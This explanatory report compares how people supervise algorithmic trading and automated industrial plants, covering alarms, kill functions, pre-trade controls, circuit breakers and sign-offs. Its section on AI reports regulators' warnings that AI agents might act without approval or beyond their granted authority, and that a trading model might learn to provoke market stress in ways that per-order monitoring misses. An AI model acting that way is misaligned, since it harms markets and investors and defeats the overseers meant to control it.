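# Human oversight of automated trading and industrial control systems

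## How people supervise trading algorithms and automated plants

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Chemical plants, refineries and power stations work this way. So do the trading desks of banks and specialist firms, where a trader may decide what to sell and leave a program to work out when and in what amounts. In both settings, the automated system acts faster, or for longer, than anyone can follow step by step, but the rules still rely on people to notice trouble, stop it and take responsibility for what they allow to go ahead.

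Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. ESMA (2026), the European Union's supervisor of securities markets, issued guidance on it in February 2026. According to JD Supra's summary of the guidance, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, a trade still counts as algorithmic when people intervene along the way. In *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets, distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which choose what to buy or sell, from execution algorithms, which carry out the decision.

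### The path of an order

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker set out to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, to hedge part of a client's trade. The FCA later fined the broker £27.8 million and reconstructed the order minute by minute in its *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader entered the order in an order management system, the software traders use to enter and track orders. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the basket's value, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader then checked the total in only one field. Because a data feed had failed, the software multiplied the quantity by a default price of minus one, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total. The firm's monitoring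 desks checked orders at later stages, so only the trader was checking this one at the time.

The basket then went through the pre-trade controls, automatic checks that an order must pass before it leaves the firm. A hard block stops the order and the trader cannot override it, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can override. The basket set off 711 warnings, all in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of large financial firms and imposed its own fine. The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader overrode the soft blocks without scrolling through the list, then clicked "OK" on a second window that showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

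The surviving orders went to Citigroup's electronic trading system, which rejected seven more because of missing data and closed markets. The other 284, worth $189 billion, went to an execution algorithm, a program that splits large orders into slices and sends them to the market over time. It was scheduled to trade until the end of the day and aimed for the average price weighted by trading volume. A router sent the slices to exchanges in 13 countries. While the algorithm was selling, four automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, some because the share price had moved more than 15 per cent since the order arrived.

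Several people could have intervened. One desk monitored orders from inside the firm, but its staff were on leave, and eight minutes before the trade it had handed over to a desk that normally covered outside clients. Within six seconds the covering desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders. Instead of escalating them, its staff telephoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. At 09:07 the trader looked at a risk screen and saw a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one. After several attempts he or she cancelled the order at 09:10:30, by which time the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A separate risk team, whose system filtered out all but eight of the alerts, sent its first email at 09:31.

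Exchanges also apply their own limits. The PRA found that one exchange rejected an order from the same broker in May 2018 because it exceeded a cap of €20 million per order. Exchange staff may also need to reach someone at the firm quickly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016, which sets organisational rules for firms that trade by algorithm, requires firms to keep their monitoring staff reachable by the exchange at all times.

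### The path of a plant disturbance

*Control systems*, older guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a stirred tank in which chemicals react and give off heat. If the stirrer loses its blades, the liquid passes less heat to the cooling system, and the reaction can run away.

Whether anyone learns of the fault in time depends first on the sensor. A speed sensor shows nothing wrong because the shaft still turns, but a torque sensor detects the fault at once. If the plant has only a speed sensor on the shaft, the earliest sign will be a rising temperature.

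That reading goes to the control system, which acts to hold the temperature down, for example by opening a cooling-water valve further. The system corrects most small disturbances without the operator. If the temperature keeps climbing past a set level, an alarm sounds. In a control room, an alarm means that something is wrong and the operator must act within a limited time. HSE advises that every alarm should have a defined response, and that engineers should set the level to give the operator enough time to complete that response before things get worse.

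*Alarm information in fault diagnosis*, which drew on interviews, questionnaires and observation, identified six stages in an operator's response to an alarm: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. Accepting an alarm means only that someone has acknowledged it. In a case from CCPS's *Layers of Protection* (2002), a safety bulletin for manufacturing staff, someone had acknowledged a vessel's high-pressure alarm, assuming the instrument was faulty. Where a plant relies on an alarm to prevent a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses as a single safety function, so the function fails if a valve sticks, even if the operator responds promptly.

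If the operator doesn't act, or the action doesn't work, the temperature reaches the trip point of the safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves that is separate from the normal controls and automatically brings the plant to a safe state. In this example, it might cut off the feed and inject a chemical that stops the reaction. If the pressure still rises, a relief valve releases material before the vessel exceeds its specified overpressure, though the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) cautions that the valve's effectiveness depends on the conditions in which it is used. Both steps happen without human approval, so people affect them mainly beforehand, when they test, maintain or switch off the devices.

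### Three tasks for people

Both paths ask people to do three things that are easy to run together under the word "oversight".

People approve actions before the system takes them. The trader did this by clicking "OK". Approval is more formal when a pre-trade control has blocked an order and the firm still wants to send it. Under the European Commission's regulation, the risk management function must then verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, for that trade only and in exceptional circumstances. The closest equivalent in a plant is permission to override a trip, which HSE expects the site to authorise, record and review.

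Supervisors also watch the system while it runs, and interrupt it when necessary. This work has no natural end, and for most of a shift no intervention is needed. The Commission's regulation requires alerts to appear within five seconds of the event, but it requires the staff who receive them only to respond "in a timely manner".

People also sign off changes to the system. A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval, required before an action or change goes ahead. The regulation requires someone designated by senior management to authorise each new or substantially updated trading algorithm. It also requires a record of who made and who approved any material change to the software. In 2018 the FCA praised firms that put each stage of development before an independent committee with members from risk, compliance, legal and technology, and criticised those where a few people, none of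 them independent, signed off at the end. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms, found that some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. For plants, HSE asks for a system that prevents unauthorised modifications and does the harder job of making sure that authorised ones "are not ill conceived".

Someone who approves a change to a system has to judge its effect on everything the system will later handle, not just on a single order, and conditions may be different by then. In the Citigroup case, for example, staff raised a price limit from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the incident two years later. The FCA concluded that a 5 per cent limit would have suspended more of the orders.

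### Four ways in which attention fails

Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to alarms after many false, trivial or repeated ones. The alarms themselves cause it, because people who have learned that an alarm usually means nothing stop treating it as new information.

Automation bias and complacency both involve trust in automation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking other evidence, or to miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. Complacency is reduced monitoring of automation that has been reliable so far. An operator can become complacent in a control room that has had no alarms for a week, so a plant that cuts its alarms to a sensible number addresses a cause of alarm fatigue but may do nothing about complacency.

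Approval fatigue is a decline in how carefully people review requests for approval when there are many requests and nearly all are harmless. Repetition also causes alarm fatigue, but tired operators tend to do nothing about an alarm because the process continues without a response. An action that needs approval waits for an answer, so tired approvers tend to say yes to clear the queue and get work done.

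A single incident seldom shows which of these was at work. The trader who accepted −58,000,000 relied on one computed figure and ignored the others, which looks like automation bias. But that figure was also exactly what the trader had meant to enter, and people checking their own work tend to stop at the answer they expect. The override of the soft blocks may have resulted from approval fatigue, or more from a window that hid 693 of its 711 lines.

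### What it means to stop safely

Events usually move faster in trading than in industrial plants. An index of continental European shares stood just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes of the first Citigroup sales. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the incident of July 1994, according to HSE. The difference is partly due to design. Plant engineers can give operators more time by setting alarms to sound earlier, and a trading firm can give its traders more time by selling slowly. Because of the algorithm's schedule and the automatic suspensions, less than one per cent of the $189 billion had been sold by the time the Citigroup trader cancelled the order. Some plant processes are also fast, and a chemical reaction that accelerates with its own heat can escalate before the operator can respond.

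Mistaken trades are also easier to remedy than a burst vessel or an injured worker, which no later transaction can offset. A completed sale stands, but the firm can buy the shares back at whatever the market price is by then. Its loss is financial, $48 million in Citigroup's case. Other investors who traded at the disturbed prices may have lost money too.

In both industries, stopping an automated system does not necessarily make it safe. A trading firm's emergency stop, called the kill function, cancels some or all of its unexecuted orders at once. Orders that have already gone through leave the firm with an open position, a holding that gains or loses value as the market moves. If the algorithm was halfway through a hedge, the firm is left half hedged. The European Commission's regulation requires firms to have a plan for managing outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut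 an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. A sudden shutdown can also affect other traders, who may rely on the firm to take the other side of their trades. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of this liquidity.

Whether a plant can safely be shut down depends on whether the process stays safe when left alone. Some equipment can be made safe by closing a valve or cutting the power. HSE points out that other processes need continued action, such as emergency cooling, so an operator who switched everything off would also remove the protection. A stop can also create a new danger or an expensive mess, and people who fear one will work around the devices that might cause it. AIChE (2019) described a plant that used steam pressure to push a slurry through its pipes. The slurry tended to solidify if it stopped moving, so staff ran the pressure control by hand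 and bypassed the high-pressure interlock. The site had also disabled the relief valves because they leaked. When part of the power failed, the pressure rose to a dangerous level, and the accident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage.

There are three main views of what people should do in these systems. One is that a trained person must watch the system and be able to stop it. Another is that limits must act automatically, as a hard block or a safety instrumented system does. The third is that sign-off mostly records who is responsible. People who hold these views disagree on five questions of fact: how many alarms people can handle, whether reliable automation makes them careless, whether they intervene early enough and effectively, whether they read what they approve, and whether a second signature catches errors.

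## The case for a person who watches and can stop the system

A human supervisor can notice faults that the designer of an automatic system didn't anticipate. An engineer who writes an automatic rule has to choose in advance what to measure and what value counts as too much. In HSE's example of the stirred tank, a designer who fits only a speed sensor assumes that if the shaft is turning, the liquid is being stirred. An operator might notice that the temperature is rising slowly for no obvious reason, or that the motor is drawing less current than it did yesterday, and work out that the stirrer has lost its blades.

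A person may also know the purpose of an action. The Citigroup trader cancelled the sale after seeing a short position where there should have been a long one. An automatic limit could have rejected that $444 billion order because it was too large for any client, but most mistaken orders are smaller. Selling a few million dollars' worth of a share can be right for one client and wrong for another. A trader who knows what the order was meant to do can catch the mistake, which software that receives only the order can't do.

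People who hold this view also want someone to be accountable for the result. A supervisor who could have stopped a system but let it run has made a decision that an employer or regulator can question. This is fair only if the supervisor had the information, time and authority to stop the system. Much of the law on supervision is meant to ensure that supervisors have all three.

### Who has to watch a trading algorithm

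RTS 6, a regulatory technical standard, is the European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Article 16 of the UK text, *General Organisational Requirements*, requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time during the hours when it sends orders to trading venues, including trading by clients under the firm's code. A firm active in several markets or products must also look for disorder across them, since trading that seems normal on one exchange may be part of a problem on another.

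The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this monitoring, and so must either the risk management function or a risk control function that the firm sets up for the purpose. The UK text requires this second monitor because it has an "and" after the trader. The European Commission's text of July 2016 joined all three monitors with a single "or", so a firm could have argued that the trader alone was enough.

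The case for the second monitor is that the trader, who knows best what the algorithm should be doing, is also the least impartial person available. The trader may have caused the error, or may hope that a losing position will recover. The second monitor must therefore not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader. An outside company may do the monitoring if it meets the same conditions. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, gives two examples of monitors who don't meet them. The head of a trading desk isn't independent of the traders on it, and an IT department lacks the powers and procedures to challenge a trader, however well it understands the software.

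RTS 6 also requires a firm to employ enough staff who understand its algorithms, its strategies and how it monitors them, and to keep their training up to date. Risk and compliance staff must have enough skill to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. The firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for out-of-hours emergencies, so that people with the authority to act can reach each other in time.

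The five-second limit also applies to alerts that the system must raise when an algorithm's orders trigger a circuit breaker, an exchange's automatic halt in trading. Staff have no such deadline for responding. According to a recital in the European Commission's text, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose, they should act promptly, allowing for cost and for how efficient staff and systems can reasonably be. A firm can therefore measure whether its alerts comply, but whether its staff responded quickly enough is a matter of judgement.

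A person monitoring trading has more possible responses than a pre-trade control. A hard block stops one order. ESMA notes that staff may respond to an alert during trading by suspending an algorithm for a single share, market or client, switching it off altogether, or withdrawing from the market. It also expects monitoring staff to look for unusual activity after repeated soft blocks, even if the trader had a good reason to override each one.

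A firm whose traders approve every order before it goes out must still supervise its trading with both monitors, though some firms have hoped that approval would let them avoid these duties. ESMA counts this as algorithmic trading because a program has still set part of the order, although a firm might argue that it falls outside the EU's definition, which refers to "limited or no human intervention". An algorithm falls outside the rules if it only alerts a trader to an opportunity and no algorithm then executes the trade.

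### The power to stop

A person monitoring automated trading needs to be able to stop it, so Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a kill function that can cancel orders at any or all of the trading venues the firm is connected to. The firm must also be able to use its records to trace each order to the algorithm and to the trader, desk or client responsible, so that staff can cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place.

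Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or always be able to contact someone who does. The firm needs a written policy on when to use it. This policy is part of the firm's arrangements for disruptive incidents, which it must review and test every year. Cancelling orders can itself cause harm, so the policy has to cover more than how to operate the kill function.

When a firm rents its algorithms, the supplier may control the software. ESMA advises such firms to ensure the contract lets them monitor, suspend or end the trading unconditionally, without the supplier's consent or help.

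In Britain, the PRA has added expectations for the banks and large investment firms it supervises, focused on who is in charge. Under PRA's *SS5/18* (2018), a firm's governing body, or its risk committee, should approve the framework for overseeing algorithmic trading. The framework should state who owns the kill-switch controls, who keeps the lists of algorithms and risk controls accurate, and who runs the incident review process. The expectations also cover products outside financial regulation, such as currencies bought for immediate delivery (PRA, *Algorithmic trading*, 2018). Naming an owner in advance matters because staff who are unsure whether they may stop a profitable desk in an emergency are likely to ask someone else first.

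The FCA's August 2025 review covered principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. According to the law firm CMS, most understood their obligations under RTS 6, but their compliance varied significantly even after allowing for differences in size and complexity. The review introduced no new rules, according to another law firm, Charles Russell Speechlys.

### Keeping plant operators fit to watch

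American pipeline companies work under a control-room rule that the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration issued in 2009. It covers the controllers who monitor and operate gas or oil pipelines remotely, often from hundreds of miles away. The rule deals more than RTS 6 does with the everyday conditions that can leave a competent person unable to do the job, since RTS 6 is mostly about who watches the system and what they can do.

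One of these is doubt about who has authority. The company must define what controllers may decide and do in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, including when someone else notices the problem first. Since a 2017 amendment, it must also define who else may direct or overrule a controller's technical actions.

Another problem is an alarm system that no longer reflects the state of the pipeline. Each company must have a written alarm management plan. At least once a month, it must identify safety-related points where staff have suppressed an alarm, where false alarms have occurred, or where a manually entered value has stayed in place longer than the maintenance work required. Each year it must check that the alarms sound at the correct values. It must also review each controller's total workload, including alarms, to make sure they have enough time to analyse and react to alarms. The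 rule doesn't set a maximum number of alarms.

To limit fatigue, shift patterns must leave controllers enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, and controllers and their supervisors must learn to recognise the effects of tiredness. The company must set a maximum number of working hours, but it chooses the maximum itself and may exceed it in an emergency. It also needs a handover procedure that specifies what the outgoing controller must tell the incoming one. A slow leak may not be obvious from any single reading, so a controller who doesn't know that the pressure has been falling since the previous shift has to detect the trend again.

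The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and licenses individual operators. At conventional nuclear plants, only licensed operators, or trainees under their direction, may handle a reactor's controls. While the reactor is running, a licensed operator must be at the controls at all times, and a licensed senior operator must be in the control room. Applicants take a written examination and an operating test. Licences last six years, and holders must pass another operating test every year.

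The same rules are unusually direct in relying on people to handle what designers didn't foresee. In an emergency, the plant may depart from its licence conditions if it must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action that would adequately protect them is immediately apparent. Someone of at least senior operator rank must approve the departure first. The regulator thus accepts that following its rules could be the wrong thing to do, and leaves the decision to a trained person on the spot. That person works alongside automatic protection, which shuts the reactor down without waiting for anyone's approval.

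### Extending the idea to AI

The European Union's AI Act applies the same reasoning to software whose behaviour may be harder to predict. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The supervisor must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. As written, this requirement is stronger than the one for the kill function in RTS 6, which has to cancel orders but needn't leave the firm in a safe position.

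Article 14 also requires that the supervisor be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which may lead a person in charge of a machine to follow it instead. This safeguard is modest, since someone can know about the bias and still accept a wrong recommendation. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

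The high-risk list includes AI safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component here means one that protects people or equipment but isn't needed for the system to function. A program that monitors water pressure is an example. This part of the list doesn't mention chemical plants. The EU had planned to apply Article 14 to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed this to 2 December 2027.

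AI-based algorithmic trading isn't currently a high-risk use under the Act, as ESMA confirms, although the EU reviews the list every year. A trading firm that uses AI therefore takes its supervisory duties from RTS 6, which doesn't mention AI. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. Some firms already use neural networks and generative AI to produce signals that conventional trading algorithms act on, often with no human intervention in between. ESMA advises these firms to take the signals into account when designing pre-trade controls. A supervisor watching the orders would see what the firm was buying but might not be able to tell whether the reason for buying it was sound.

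For plants, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The agencies ask operators of critical infrastructure to keep people involved in decisions that affect safety, to preserve the skills staff would need if the AI failed, and to include AI failures in their incident response plans. They also advise against using large language models to make safety decisions, which would limit what a human supervisor has to catch.

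Financial regulators have said less about AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of actions with little or no human direction. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, that agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It suggested that firms consider where to place a person in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them, but it set no standard specific to agents that trade. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a trading model might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. Someone who monitors a single firm's orders could easily miss this, because each order might look reasonable. The FCA said in 2025 that it didn't plan new rules for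 AI, so oversight of trading agents still depends on RTS 6 and each firm's existing lines of responsibility.

### Errors that people caught on trading floors

Two studies of ordinary mistakes provide the best evidence that supervisors catch errors, something none of these rules shows. Most of those mistakes never came to a regulator's attention.

*Human factors in financial trading* (2016) describes an incident reporting system that Leaver and Reader set up at an energy trading firm. Staff could report online, anonymously if they wished, anything that had caused or could have caused a loss or an unwanted risk. Over two years the researchers collected about 750 usable reports, equivalent to 1.08 per cent of the firm's trades. Leaver sorted each report by the human or technical problems behind it, such as a typing slip, poor teamwork or a badly designed screen. Reader sorted half of them again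 as a check, and the two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In 70 per cent of the reports, someone or something had corrected the error before it caused a loss. The paper is inconsistent about who or what made the corrections. It defines these near misses in one passage as errors that "system controls" detected and fixed, but elsewhere it says that trading staff and cross-checks between teams caught simple slips. The 70 per cent therefore can't be used as the share of errors that people caught.

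A second study addressed that question directly. Leaver, Griffiths and Reader (2018), in *Near misses in financial trading*, took 1,000 near misses reported between January 2014 and January 2016 and coded each of them twice, once for what had caused the error and once for what had caught it. Slips and lapses caused 52 per cent, and most of those were typing errors. A report could credit more than one thing with the catch, so the percentages overlap:

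| What helped to catch the error | Share of 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|
| Teamwork | 65% |
| Situation awareness (noticing, gathering and interpreting information) | 46% |
| Computer systems and the use of software tools | 15% |
| Leadership | 2% |
| Decision making | 1% |

On these figures, the researchers credited human skills alone in about 85 per cent of the near misses. They recorded detection by the system itself in only 84 of the 1,000 cases. In a typical example, a trader entered an extra digit in a price, and a colleague whose job included checking the deal noticed it.

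Leaver and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the errors in their sample were near misses, but being a near miss was one of their criteria for selecting reports, so this isn't a success rate. The sample also excludes errors that nobody noticed. Caught errors are under-reported too, because a trader who corrects a typing mistake before anyone sees it has little reason to write it up. The same is true when a computer rejects an order and the trader re-enters it, so the study probably also undercounts errors caught by automatic checks. These gaps push the result in different directions, and because their size is unknown, no one can calculate the true share of errors that people catch.

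The coding is also uncertain. A second coder checked 250 of the cases, and agreement on what had caught the error was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.50 for teamwork and 0.55 for situation awareness. Most of the categories described human skills, which may have made it easier to credit people. Neither paper names the firm it studied, and the two collection periods overlap by a year, so some incidents may appear in both.

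Even so, the hundreds of errors that people spotted are good evidence that people catch mistakes that software misses. They are weaker evidence for the kind of supervision that Article 16 requires. The most common reason for a catch, in 340 cases, was that people were carrying out their assigned roles, which often meant checking a colleague's work. Watching an algorithm trade and deciding when to interrupt it is a different task. The checks also depended on team members talking to each other. In the earlier study, Leaver and Reader found that simple slips on their own usually ended as near misses, while incidents that combined poor teamwork with poor situation awareness were the most likely to end in failure.

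The two cases also differ in speed. The energy firm booked about 37,500 trades a year, or roughly 150 per working day. Errors often started with the trader, got past the staff who check risk, and were found only when the back office processed the deal. At that pace, a colleague who reads the paperwork an hour later may still have time to correct a wrong price. The same check would have come too late for Citigroup's algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares in well under an hour.

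## The case for limits that act without a person

Some safeguards have to work before anyone could read an alert. Safety engineers and market regulators therefore argue that a safeguard must act on its own where harm can happen faster than people can respond, or where people often fail at the task. On this view, people still decide in advance the limit at which the safeguard acts.

In trading, the case for automatic limits rests mostly on speed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave an example in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). An algorithm that can send more than 1,000 orders a second malfunctions and keeps sending an order for 300 shares at $20, worth $6,000. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Even if they took only one minute, the orders would total $360 million, whereas an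 automatic check that every order must pass can stop the first one.

A plant operator may have half an hour to respond to a problem and still fail. Three engineers, Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar, wrote in CEP (2017), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, that operators more often miss the problem or mistake its cause than turn the wrong valve after working out the right action, which seldom happens. Extra time doesn't reliably prevent these errors, because people tend to explain away readings that conflict with what they already believe. An operator with the wrong explanation may spend the extra minutes acting on it.

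### Five checks on every order

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to apply five automatic controls before its orders reach an exchange. The errors in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Control | What it limits | An error it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The price of an order, both singly and over a set period | Offering a £10 share for £1 |
| Maximum order value | The money value of an order | Typing a sum of money into the box for quantity |
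| Maximum order volume | The number of shares or units in an order | Adding three zeros to an order for a very cheap share |
| Maximum message limit | The number of orders a firm submits, changes or cancels | A program that places and cancels the same order in a loop |
| Repeated execution throttle | The number of times a trading strategy runs | A strategy that restarts whenever it finishes |

The limits on value and volume overlap, but a firm needs both. An order for a million shares at a penny each is worth only £10,000, yet it may exceed what the market trades in a day. Unlike the other four limits, the throttle makes the trading system switch itself off after a set number of repetitions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. That person can take as long as the decision needs, because the system isn't trading in the meantime.

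The European Commission's regulation also requires firms to count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it. Otherwise a fast algorithm could send hundreds of orders checked against a total that was a few seconds old. Firms must set further limits on their market and credit risk, taking account of their capital, their strategy and how long they have traded by algorithm. They must automatically block any order that threatens those limits, and any order from a trader they know lacks permission to trade the product.

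A new algorithm starts under tighter limits. Before using it, the firm must limit the number of products it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of exchanges it can reach. The ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review introduced algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server so that an order that breached a limit couldn't leave the firm.

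Limits on order size are harder to apply to an execution algorithm, because it splits one large "parent" order into many small "child" orders. A mistaken parent order for €1 billion could leave the firm as ten thousand child orders of €100,000, each of which looks ordinary. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply value and volume limits to the parent order as well as to each child order. It also expects firms to keep a running total of the child orders, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop and sells more than the size of the parent order.

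### What counts as a hard block

ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls in 2024, prompted by the flash crash in Nordic markets that followed the Citigroup error of May 2022. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but these varied between firms and weren't always robust. Guidance issued in February 2026 makes hard blocks compulsory and soft blocks optional, though ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks.

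A block is hard only if neither the trader nor the trading desk can override it. A block they can override with a second person's consent still isn't hard, unless the firm must first thoroughly review the limit itself. Risk management and compliance staff must take part in any change to the limit. The trader also mustn't be able to get round the block by splitting an order into pieces that each fall below the limit. Where possible, the firm should write the limit into the algorithm's code so that the algorithm can't generate a larger order.

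This is stricter than the common office arrangement of letting a colleague approve an exception. ESMA seems to reason that a limit still depends on people if two of them on a busy desk can waive it. Yet Article 15 does allow a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked, in exceptional circumstances and with the approvals described earlier. The two provisions are consistent if the controls always block the order first, without anyone having to be alert, and someone outside the desk decides whether to release it.

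ESMA lets each firm set the values of its own limits. A market maker, which constantly offers to buy and sell, needs different limits from a broker that carries out large client orders, and a limit that suits a heavily traded share would be far too loose for one that rarely trades. Firms should base the limits on quantitative data, record their reasons and count how often each control acts. If a control never acts, it may be too loose, and if it acts all day, it is probably interfering with proper orders.

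### The American market access rule

In 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. At the time, some brokers offered "sponsored access", which let customers bypass the broker's systems and send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifying code. The industry called this access "naked" when no pre-trade controls checked the orders. The broker was legally responsible for the trades but might not know about them, and some brokers relied on the customer's assurance that it had controls. The SEC concluded that controls applied only after an order had gone out were inadequate. The rule ended naked access, but brokers could still offer sponsored access if the orders passed through pre-trade controls.

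The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look mistaken because the price or size is outside set bounds or because they duplicate another order. The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must also review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the system complies.

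The American rule covers both manual and algorithmic orders, whereas Article 15 covers only algorithmic trading. The American rule is also less specific, requiring controls "reasonably designed" to achieve a result but leaving the broker to choose them, because the SEC accepted that one design wouldn't suit everyone. A filter for duplicate orders, for instance, may have to let more orders through for a high-speed trading firm, which repeats orders on purpose, than for a broker whose customers are private investors.

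Checks take time, so without a uniform rule, a broker in high-speed trading would be faster if it skipped them. Wedbush Securities, a broker that commented on the proposal, argued that applying the same filters to everyone's orders would remove that advantage.

### Halting a whole market

Limits within each firm can't stop a fall that many firms cause together while each stays within its own limits. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered. Exchanges have their own automatic limits for such events. A circuit breaker halts trading after a large fall, and a price band prevents trades in a share outside a set range around its recent price.

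American exchanges automatically halt trading both across the whole market and in single shares. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below its previous close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes late in the day. A fall of 13 per cent causes another halt, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Each share also has a moving price band, and if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

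The market-wide halts date from the crash of October 1987. *Critical Market Crashes* gives the main arguments for them. A pause lets firms settle what they owe and check that others are solvent. It also makes clear that a market can absorb only so much one-sided selling. The argument against halts is that traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the limit seems to pull prices towards it. The opposite, in which trading becomes calmer as prices near the limit, is called the cooling-off effect.

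The evidence is divided. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that in October 1987 some of the largest cumulative losses occurred in France, Switzerland and Israel, which had stringent circuit breakers. This counts against treating a halt as a reliable cure, particularly for a crash that builds over several days. It doesn't show that the breakers made things worse, since countries with more fragile markets may be more inclined to adopt them. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports a calming effect for Chinese shares and describes earlier findings as conflicting. One study it cites, using Tokyo Stock Exchange data from 2001 to 2005, found that shares that fell to their lower limit did not trade more erratically afterwards. They would have if the limit had merely delayed the selling.

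China also had the best-known apparent case of a magnet effect. In January 2016 it introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator then suspended it. The two thresholds were so close that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell at once. But investors were also alarmed about the currency that week, so nobody can say how much of the selling the breaker caused.

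The American thresholds are further apart. They triggered trading halts on four days in March 2020, and the market fell by less than 13 per cent on each of those days. This is consistent with the halts having a calming effect, but doesn't show what would have happened without them. The spacing of the limits probably matters as much as whether a market has them. In either case, a halt gives people time to think, so it depends more on human judgement than a hard block does.

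### Automatic protection in a plant

The logic unit of a safety instrumented system compares a sensor's reading with the trip point and, if the reading is too high, moves a valve or switch to a safe position. Engineers often design the valve so that air pressure holds it open and a spring closes it. If the power or air supply fails, the valve closes. As a result, many faults in the safety system itself cause a shutdown rather than a loss of protection.

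Engineers decide how much of this protection a plant needs with a method called layer of protection analysis. They start with one fault that could lead to an accident and estimate how often it occurs. They list the safeguards that could each stop the accident on their own, and estimate each one's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Multiplying the frequency of the fault by these probabilities gives the expected frequency of the accident. If that is higher than the company or regulator will tolerate, the engineers add a safeguard or improve one.

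International standards grade automatic safety functions by how often they fail when needed. A function at safety integrity level 1 fails between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100, and each higher level is ten times more reliable. Trading regulation has no equivalent. RTS 6 requires firms to have and test price collars but sets no maximum failure rate for them.

### When an operator counts as a safeguard

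An operator's response to an alarm can count as a safeguard in the calculation, usually under four conditions. The response must be independent of the original fault and of the other safeguards, so the alarm can't come from the sensor whose failure caused the trouble. The operator must have enough time to notice the alarm, work out what it means and finish responding before the accident. The response must be a specific, documented action, and the operator must have been trained in it.

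Engineers typically assume that the operator will fail 1 time in 10. According to CEP, that figure applies to a simple, well-documented action with clear and reliable signs that it is needed. Engineers usually don't assume a lower rate, partly because it would be hard to prove. A technician can repeatedly test a valve under conditions much like those in a real emergency, but nobody can do that with a tired operator facing an unfamiliar fault at four in the morning.

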